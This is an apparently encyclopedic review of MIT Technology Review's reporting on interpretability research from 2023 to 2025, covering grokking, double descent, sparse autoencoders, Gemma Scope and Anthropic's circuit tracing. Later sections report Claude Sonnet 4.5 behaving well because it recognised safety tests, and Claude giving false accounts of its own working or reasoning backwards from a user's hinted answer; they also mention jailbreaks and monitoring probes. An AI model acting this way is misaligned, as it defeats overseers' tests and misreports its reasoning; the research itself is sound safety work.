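# MIT Technology Review's reporting on AI interpretability research, 2023 to 2025

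## The magazine's coverage and its March 2024 article on why large models work

MIT Technology Review is the technology magazine of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between 2023 and 2025 it ran a string of articles on interpretability research, which tries to find out what happens inside neural networks. Most of them concern large language models (LLMs): neural networks, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, that learn to predict the next piece of text. Will Douglas Heaven is the magazine's main writer on the subject. The articles that matter here are these:

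- August 2023: Heaven's *Large language models aren't people*, on what exam scores measure when a machine sits the exam.
- March 2024: Heaven's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, with a companion newsletter by Melissa Heikkilä, *Nobody knows how AI works*, on 5 March.
- November 2024: an article on finding concepts inside Google DeepMind's Gemma and Anthropic's Claude with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a mix of a few concepts.
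- March 2025: an article on circuit tracing, Anthropic's way of following the steps by which Claude reaches an answer.
- Later in 2025: articles on an OpenAI model designed for transparency, and on the "personas" that models can take on.

In January 2026 the magazine's yearly list of breakthrough technologies included mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal steps by which a network produces its output. Heaven wrote that entry too (MIT Technology Review Italia, *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026*, 2026).

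The magazine appears to have published little on interpretability in 2023. In May, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and score explanations for every neuron in the older GPT-2 (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023), though OpenAI itself called the explanations imperfect. In October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented evidence that patterns of activity across many neurons are better units of analysis than single neurons. Searches found no article in the magazine on either study. The earliest interpretability article found is from March 2024, though an earlier one could exist.

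In 2023 Heaven wrote about testing. His August article reports that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten coding problems from before 2021, when its training data stopped, and none out of ten from after, in a test by the machine-learning engineer Horace He. It also describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered a story about a mislabelled bag of popcorn by making the bag transparent, after which GPT-3 got the character's belief wrong. The article turns to the inside of the models only at the end, where Ullman says that a technique for finding out what models have actually learned would persuade him more than another test score.

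### Parameters, training and overfitting

A neural network contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a program shows the network examples, measures its error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The aim is generalisation, meaning right answers on inputs that were not among the examples. The typical failure is overfitting, which Heaven illustrates with a chart of dots. A straight line misses some of them, while a wiggly line through every dot fits the training data exactly but misses the next dot.

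A model with more parameters can fit a curve with more bends. Textbook statistics therefore predicts that as models grow, their error on new data falls, reaches a low point and rises again, forming a U-shaped curve. Heaven's March 2024 article starts from the observation that the largest models, with up to a trillion parameters, don't seem to follow this pattern. "Our theoretical analysis is so far off what these models can do," the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin told him. In her newsletter, Heikkilä cited the same lack of understanding to warn about AI products. According to Best of AI's summary, her examples include a customer-service chatbot that invented a policy and cost Air Canada a refund.

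### Grokking

Heaven's article opens with an accidental discovery at OpenAI. Two researchers, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, wanted to know how many example sums a language model must see before it can add any two numbers. At first their models memorised the examples and failed on new sums, but after the pair left some runs going for days instead of hours, the models could add. The researchers called this behaviour grokking, in which a model suddenly moves from memorising its training examples to solving new ones, long after it has fitted the examples. Alethea Power, who led the team, gave a slightly different account in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* in April 2024, saying that a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop the run.

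The magazine's account makes it easy to miss how small the experiment was. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, used a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, with only two layers and about 400,000 parameters. A trillion-parameter model is 2.5 million times bigger. Each training example was one cell of a table such as addition modulo 97, which is arithmetic on a clock with 97 hours, rather than ordinary text. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The researchers withheld some of the addition table's 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells and tested whether the network could fill them in. The phrase "any two numbers" in Heaven's account therefore means any two out of 97.

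Their showcase run trained a model on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on that half was close to perfect before step 1,000. On the withheld half, the model showed very little sign of learning until step 100,000 and reached near-perfect accuracy only around step 1,000,000. Heaven compares the change to a lightbulb switching on. It looks that sudden on the chart because the time axis is logarithmic, but the climb may have taken several hundred thousand steps.

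He does write that this happens "in certain cases", and the qualifier is needed. Power and colleagues saw the long delay when the training set was barely big enough for the task. With more data, accuracy on training examples and new ones rose more or less together. The network failed to learn one of their tables, for a cubic polynomial, even when trained on 95% of the cells. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports the effect outside arithmetic, for images, film reviews and molecules, but it is less dramatic there and the set-up is somewhat non-standard.

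The more serious problem is that the article omits a relevant study. Heaven quotes Lauro Langosco of the University of Cambridge, who says, "I don't think there's a consensus about what exactly is going on," and adds nothing further. Yet fourteen months earlier Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had taken a grokked network apart and found out how it adds. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data.

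The method it had learned is trigonometry. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113 for some whole number k, and represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the values for a and b with a school identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Together with the matching identity for the sine, this gives the angle for a + b. The wrap-around of clock arithmetic requires no extra step, because a full turn of a circle ends where it began. Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

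With a single k this would be fragile, because some wrong answer always scores about 0.998. The network used five values of k and added up the scores. A wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one on one circle scores much lower on others, so the right answer has a clearly higher total.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing frequencies from the network. Without the five key frequencies it did no better than chance, and without all the others it did slightly better than before. They also tracked the learning as it happened by measuring the network's error with only the key frequencies in place, and then with only those removed. The network first memorised answers, then built the trigonometric circuit while its test score barely moved. The score jumped in the last phase, as weight decay, which continually shrinks parameters during training, removed the memorised answers.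 Hattie Zhou, a researcher whom Heaven quotes, wonders whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning, and for this one task the measurements could already show learning that the test score missed.

Langosco's remark still holds for the broader question of why grokking occurs. In Nanda's experiments it never happened without a pressure on the parameters such as weight decay, but Power's showcase run had no weight decay. The trigonometric method is also not the only one that networks learn. Quanta's April 2024 article, which did report Nanda's result, also described a team at MIT that trained many networks on clock arithmetic. About 40% of the resulting algorithms were versions of the trigonometric method, called the "clock" method, or of a related "pizza" method, and the team could not decipher the rest. Belkin told Quanta that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean"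 of what networks do. A year later, Quanta's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reported that language models also sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task.

Later work on the small tables examined why multiplication had looked messier than addition, with no short list of key frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers looking for the wrong kind of frequency. When the modulus p is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number g, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, with g = 3, the number 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. The network turns multiplication into addition in this way and then uses a clock. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tables are the same up to a renaming of the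 symbols, so the result is not very surprising, but it resolves a remaining question.

### Double descent

Heaven's other main example is double descent. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that error can fall again after the U-shaped curve. In one experiment they fitted a simple model to 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding parameters. Error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 parameters, one for each image, where the model could only just fit the training data exactly. Past the peak, the error fell again and ended below the lowest point of the U.

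Belkin's explanation, which Heaven reports, is a version of Occam's razor. At the peak, only a contorted curve can pass through every data point. With more parameters, many curves fit exactly, and some are smooth. The 2018 paper illustrates this with ten points on a chart: a curve with 40 random components needed coefficients with a total size of about 695 to pass through them all, while one with 4,000 needed only about 159. Heaven's description of bigger models as having more curves to try makes finding a smooth one sound like luck, but in Belkin's simple models the fitting procedure picks the smallest coefficients by design. A similar preference in ordinary neural networks was a conjecture.

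This part of the article contains two slips. Heaven calls the curve W-shaped, but it goes down, up and down again, without the last stroke of a W. He also says that researchers dubbed the behaviour "benign overfitting", but that term means that a model fits noisy training data exactly, errors included, and still predicts well. Double descent is the shape of the curve as models grow or train for longer, and it includes a peak where overfitting is harmful. At that peak, Belkin and colleagues' model fitted its training images exactly but could not classify new ones at all.

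A larger problem is that Heaven presents double descent as the best-known example of how big models, especially LLMs, defy statistics. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size, possibly because of ordinary practices such as stopping training early. Belkin and colleagues had warned that many networks of the time were too small to reach the second descent on a big enough data set, such as a million photographs in a thousand categories. Why LLMs generalise so well remains a puzzle, but double descent is weak evidence that it is one.

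The article then describes an objection from Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, and her colleagues. They argue that double descent is, in Heaven's words, "an illusion" that comes from counting parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined Belkin's experiments in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. The clearest case is decision trees, which sort examples into "leaves". A tree can have at most one leaf per training example, so to add parameters past that point, Belkin's team averaged over several full-grown trees. The horizontal axis of their chart therefore changed its meaning exactly where the second descent began. When Curth's team varied the size of the trees and the number of trees separately, neither curve had two descents. They could also move the peak or make it vanish by changing the point at which they switched from growing a tree to adding trees.

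Curth and colleagues also proposed a better way to count parameters. All the models in question predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers, and the spread of those weights indicates how many parameters a model effectively uses. A method that averages the k nearest of n examples has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, copying the single nearest one gives 10,000 effective parameters, and averaging the nearest ten gives 1,000. Curth and colleagues measured the effective number on new inputs and found that it stops growing where the second descent starts. When this number is on the horizontal axis, the curves fold back into a U.

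Heaven describes the argument correctly but overstates its reach when he writes that, with a different measure, "large models might conform to classical statistics just fine." The paper covers trees, boosting (another way of combining trees) and linear regression. It deliberately leaves out neural networks and calls the extension to them a "non-trivial" direction for future research. The two camps also disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Both find that extra parameters past the peak make predictions smoother, but they dispute whether this breaks the textbook rule or only shows that people had been counting the wrong thing.

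### Emergent abilities

Grokking is a jump over the course of training, but researchers have also reported jumps from one model size to the next. Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Nanda and colleagues summarize that paper as showing that scores on many benchmarks rose abruptly with model size, while error in predicting text fell smoothly.

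Schaeffer and colleagues objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such a leap can come from the scoring rule. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, that a model has the same chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, and that the test gives credit only if all five are right. A model with a per-digit accuracy of 0.5 scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. At 0.7 it scores 0.17, and at 0.9 it scores 0.59. The score at 0.9 is about 19 times the score at 0.5, even though per-digit accuracy has less than doubled. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the same models' scores would rise steadily.

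The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much follows from it. Three correct digits out of five are no use to someone who needs the whole answer, so for that person the ability did arrive late. A smooth curve helps with forecasting only if someone measures it in advance. Grokking suggests that a jump in the score and gradual change underneath can both be real. Nanda's network did go from failing to passing, and quantities inside it had been changing well before that.

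Heaven only touches on this dispute. He writes that many of GPT-4's abilities surprised its makers. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak tells him that even in hindsight it is hard to say why certain capabilities emerged when they did, and Langosco says that nobody will know what GPT-5 can do until OpenAI has trained and tested it. Heaven does not define emergence or mention the scoring objection. That is a little odd, since he had written a whole article on how test scores mislead about six months earlier.

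## The November 2024 article on finding concepts inside Gemma and Claude

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed had one layer and did one kind of sum, but Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized language model from Google DeepMind, has 42 layers and handles any text, so nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for inside it. Scott J Mulligan's *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's "mind"* (November 2024) describes a method for finding them, the sparse autoencoder. DeepMind had applied it to its Gemma 2 models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic had applied it to Claude.

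### Neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single unit in the model, and its activation is a number that changes with the text. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of the tools that Mulligan wrote about. In practice, one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) saw this when they looked through 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet by hand in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

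The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, or geometrically to a direction in the space of activations. With n neurons, this space has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but when n is large it has room for far more that are almost at right angles. A model could use these to store more concepts than it has neurons. Overlapping patterns interfere with each other, but the interference stays low as long as few concepts are active at once. In DeepMind's example, a model will use the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein but probably not for one about omelettes.

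A toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows the effect. Suppose "dog" is the pattern (1, 0), "bridge" is (−0.6, 0.8) and "poem" is (−0.6, −0.8). At strength 2, a text about a bridge produces the activations (−1.2, 1.6), and a text about a poem produces (−1.2, −1.6). The two pairs differ, but the first neuron's value is −1.2 in both, so that neuron alone can't distinguish a bridge from a poem.

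### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to undo this mixing. It is a small second network, and its input x is the list of activations at one place in the model for one token (a word or piece of a word). An encoder turns x into a longer list f, with one number for each feature:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

Each row of the table W_e holds the pattern for one feature. Multiplying that row by x measures how much of the pattern x contains, and b_e shifts the result up or down. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the patterns of the active features:

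x′ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts both tables and both shifts to make a loss as small as possible over a great many activations:

loss = (squared distance between x and x′) + λ × (sum of the numbers in f)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. People or another language model later work out what each feature stands for by examining the texts that activate it, because the method doesn't start with a list of concepts.

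Suppose the toy model has λ = 0.1 and zero shifts, and training has found the three correct patterns. For the dog text, x is (2, 0). The encoder computes 2 for "dog" and 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2 for each of the others, ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The copy is perfect, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The list f = (3.2, 1, 1) would also return (2, 0), but its loss would be 0.52, so the penalty favours the description with fewer concepts.

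| Text | x | f (dog, bridge, poem) | x′ | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bridge, strength 2 | (−1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Dog and bridge, strength 1 each | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.16, 0.32) | 0.288 | 0.368 |

In the last row, the two patterns partly cancel on the first neuron. The autoencoder still picks the right two features but gives each a strength of 0.4 instead of 1.

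The penalty has a side effect even when only one concept is present. For the dog text, a strength of 1.95 gives a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the 0.2 at the correct strength of 2, so training pushes all strengths down a little. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind DeepMind's release, describes a different design in which each feature has its own threshold, below which it counts as off. The penalty depends on how many features are on, so it is the same at a strength of 1.95 as at 2 and doesn't push the strength down.

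### Anthropic's study and Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer model in 2023. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

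About 65% of the 34 million features in that autoencoder never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did. The features also did not capture up to a third of the variation, so even a perfect understanding of every feature would have missed part of what the model was doing.

Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well passages that activated a feature matched its apparent meaning, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It graded about 1,000 passages per feature. The passages that most strongly activated the Golden Gate Bridge feature nearly all referred to the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included references to other bridges and tourist sights. But the researchers had chosen this feature and three others because they were straightforward, so the grades are weak evidence about a typical feature.

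A fairer check compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each, then used the explanation to predict activations on unseen text. The predictions were significantly better for features. For 82% of the features examined, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most features did not simply duplicate a single neuron. It was harder to measure whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears. The team spot-checked this with the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one each time.

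To find out what a feature does, rather than when it is active, the team used steering, which means raising or lowering a feature by hand while the model runs. With the bridge feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Two less famous tests are arguably better evidence, because they produced specific wrong answers. When the researchers raised a feature for addition and asked for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. When they set a feature for coding errors far below zero, Claude predicted the output a faulty program would have given without the fault.

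Anthropic put the bridge version online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when the model was asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The company stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

MIT Technology Review doesn't appear to have covered the study or the demonstration at the time. The earliest mention found is a short passage in Mulligan's article, six months later. Mulligan describes the demonstration accurately but omits the checks that make it more than a stunt. He also omits a warning relevant to his theme. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception and power-seeking, but cautioned that a model can represent the concept of lying without ever lying.

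### What Mulligan reported about Gemma Scope

Mulligan's main subject is Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released at the end of July 2024. They cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models, whereas Anthropic had studied one layer of a model that outsiders could not inspect. Few outsiders could have built such a collection. By DeepMind's estimate, it took about 15% of the computing power used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the stored activations took up as much space as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

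He compares the autoencoder to a microscope, as DeepMind's announcement had done, and explains that a person can't make sense of the view if the magnification is too high and misses the interesting details if it is too low. DeepMind therefore trained autoencoders of different sizes, from about 16,000 features to about 1 million.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a stronger lens shows more of the same specimen, while a bigger autoencoder can divide the model's activity into different concepts. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for "dog" might be replaced by one for each breed. Lieberum and colleagues add that a bigger autoencoder may use its extra features for common combinations of concepts it already had. They did not know whether this makes it more or less useful, and they listed as an open question whether autoencoders find a model's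 "true" concepts at all.

Mulligan gives two examples of what the research could do. The first, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), is removing gender features from a classifier trained to name a person's profession from a biography. The researchers built the training data so that gender predicted profession perfectly, which let the classifier succeed by detecting gender alone. A person then looked through the features the classifier relied on and switched off those related to gender. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the test and reports that, on balanced data, the treated classifier's answers matched the person's profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54% of the time, where 50% is chance.

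Mulligan says that this reduced bias in the model, and he rightly warns that the model was very small. But the researchers repaired a classifier that they had set up to go wrong, which is a narrower achievement than removing bias from what a chatbot writes.

His second example is a well-known mistake in which some models rank 9.11 above 9.8. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that the question activated parts of a model related to Bible verses and to September 11. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so either association could lead to the wrong answer. When the researchers turned those parts down, the model answered correctly. This is good evidence that the associations contributed to the mistake, though it doesn't establish that the model was treating the numbers as dates.

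Mulligan doesn't mention that Transluce worked with neurons rather than sparse autoencoders. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the underlying database, which holds a written description of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The 9.11 result suggests that single neurons can sometimes be good enough despite their mixed meanings, though a reader of Mulligan's article would naturally count it as a success for sparse autoencoders.

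Companies instruct their chatbots not to explain how to build a bomb, but users get around such instructions with clever prompts. The article's boldest idea is that if developers could find where a model stores dangerous knowledge, they could in theory switch it off permanently, so that no prompt would bring it out. But Mulligan quotes Johnny Lin, the founder of Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, who said that steering a model away from violence also wrecked its knowledge of martial arts. An explanatory note inside Lin's quotation wrongly defines steering as adjusting the model's parameters. This kind of steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the parameters alone.

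Lin's objection is more credible because he had no reason to disparage the project. Neuronpedia built the public demonstration of Gemma Scope, and Lieberum and colleagues thank Lin in their paper, along with his colleague Joseph Bloom, whom Mulligan also quotes. Josh Batson, who praises the release, works at Anthropic and is an author of the Claude 3 Sonnet study. The only other person quoted is Neel Nanda, who runs the DeepMind team and led the work on clock arithmetic. The article mentions these affiliations but quotes no one who doubted the approach.

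### DeepMind's negative results

Nanda told Mulligan that he wanted to look inside a model and see whether it was being deceptive. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on his team published results on a related and probably easier task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. Some of these contained unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

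The team compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of detector. A probe computes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. On the new prompts it scored 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. A detector based on a single feature could not fit the training examples. One with about 20 features fitted them and handled similar prompts well, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. The team had predicted the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

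Smith and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would struggle. The features also helped the team find a flaw in the training data. One feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team corrected this before the comparison, which helped the probe too. However, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels, Nanda and colleagues found such flaws about as well with simpler methods.

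Smith and colleagues also cite results that bear directly on the hopes in Mulligan's article. In work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. They also cite poor results for unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from a model, which would be needed to switch off its knowledge of bomb-making. The team stopped prioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for exploring unexplained behaviour.

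Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The method may work better on real activations, but the result makes it harder to assume that a readable feature is one the model uses.

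### The change of direction and Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Nanda's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It had turned instead to problems that matter for safety and allow measurable progress. In its 2024 work, the team had judged its sparse autoencoders by how well they copied activations with few features. It now thought it would have learned much more, much sooner, by trying them on practical tasks. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

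The team's main example comes close to what Nanda had wished for in Mulligan's article. Anthropic's safety tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the activation pattern linked to that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique, steering along a single direction, had worked better than more complex methods.

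One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that scientific breakthroughs come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have planned theirs by asking what would produce results within ten years. Another commenter, a long-standing critic of the field, thought the outcome had been foreseeable. The team did not rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time.

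On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, an even larger set of tools. It covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, and uses a training method that fixes certain flaws found in the first version. It also provides transcoders for every layer, whereas the first version had only a single set, for Gemma 2 2B. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what a layer computes instead of copying its activations, which helps researchers follow a calculation from layer to layer. In the announcement, DeepMind again calls the tools a microscope and doesn't mention the negative results. The release is still consistent with the team's change of course, since Smith and colleagues had wanted to keep sparse autoencoders available for exploration.

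Mulligan presented Gemma Scope more as a resource for outside researchers than as a finding, and this part of his article has held up well. Outsiders have also used Gemma Scope 2 to question the method. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which draws on it and several other collections, concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Anthropic's 2024 comparison suggested the opposite, but it concerned ordinary autoencoders at a different place in the model, so both findings could be right.

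## The March 2025 article on tracing Claude's steps

A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are active inside a model, but not how one concept leads to another. Heaven's *Anthropic can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model* (27 March 2025) reports Anthropic's attempt to follow those links. The company's method, circuit tracing, finds what researchers call circuits, which are sets of connected features that together carry out a task. Anthropic published two long papers on the same day as the article. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

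Circuits weren't new, and Jack Merullo of Brown University, one of two outsiders Heaven consulted, had analyzed one in GPT-2 the year before. He praised Anthropic's work as a step forward in method and credited the company's ability to work at a large scale. Eden Biran of Tel Aviv University likewise considered it a feat of engineering to find circuits in a model as big as Claude.

### How circuit tracing works

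Heaven describes the tool as a kind of microscope that researchers point at different parts of Claude. In most of the work, however, they study a stand-in for Claude.

Claude has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and MLP layers process the information at each token with ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the lists of feature activations at the first three layers, the imitation of the third layer's output is

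y′₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

where each W is a table of weights. As with a sparse autoencoder, training favours an accurate imitation that uses few features at once. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

The researchers then study one prompt at a time, such as the second paper's "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They copy Claude's attention patterns for this prompt, hold them fixed, and add a correction wherever the stand-in is inaccurate. The corrected stand-in gives exactly Claude's output, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

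Next, a program draws a graph of influences. With attention fixed, one feature's influence on a later feature is the first feature's activation times a weight, and the influences add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, while a "capital" feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5. They contribute 2 and 3, so "say Austin" receives 5. If its threshold is 4, it switches on, but removing either contribution would keep it off.

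A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so the program prunes it, keeping the parts that most influence the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones. The resulting graph for the Dallas prompt had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin", as well as a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

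The account so far describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested whether Claude works the same way by changing the features in Claude itself. They suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, but the test was coarse because the team typically changed whole groups of features together, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect.

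### Opposites in three languages

Heaven's first example is about language. He writes that when someone asks Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, it first finds an answer using language-neutral concepts and then picks a language for the reply.

The experiments support the language-neutral part. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. However, the synonym swap worked only at about four times the normal activation, so the substituted features may not match what Claude does on its own.

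Features that track the language are active from the first few layers, in parallel with the search for an answer, so the choice of language is not really a last step. Perrigo's *Time* article, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, describes this more accurately. English is also something like the default output, because the shared features for "large" often have stronger direct links to the English word than to its equivalents in other languages. Neither article mentions this as part of the mechanism.

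### 36 + 59

To add 36 and 59, Claude uses several paths at once. One makes a rough estimate, "92ish" as Heaven puts it, and another works out from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the answer. The rough estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction without changing the answer.

Heaven writes that such strategies are unlike those Claude will have seen in its training data. Ameisen and colleagues give a milder description, in which Claude has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have, and the rest of its procedure differs from school arithmetic. They add that earlier studies had found language models adding with parallel rules of thumb, and they see a connection to the "clock" method known from small networks.

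When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. The researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from the exact digits.

Heaven leaves out a better test, in which Claude predicted the year of a journal volume in an academic reference. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when Claude predicted that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that the feature performs a general step in addition, wherever the numbers come from.

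When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating written explanations but learns to do them by a separate process. Biran told Heaven that it is therefore not enough to rely on what models say.

In *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, published in *Fortune*, Kahn (2025) reports a more worrying case than the false account of 36 + 59, where Claude's sum was at least correct. Claude had to work out a cosine that it can't calculate directly and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The graph showed that Claude worked backwards from this suggestion, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, although its written working looked like a calculation of the cosine.

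### The planned rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Heaven reports that the idea of a rabbit was active before Claude wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed that idea, the new line ended in "habit", and when they replaced it with "green", the line ended in "green". Perrigo describes another intervention, in which the team suppressed the rhyme and got "jaguar".

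The paper locates the plan at the line break, because steering changed the final word only when the researchers applied it there and not at the words that followed. The plan also affected the middle of the line, since the "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, though one of the successes they display ends in "hare". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either the transcoder had no features for the planned words, or Claude didn't plan. Heaven mentions neither figure.

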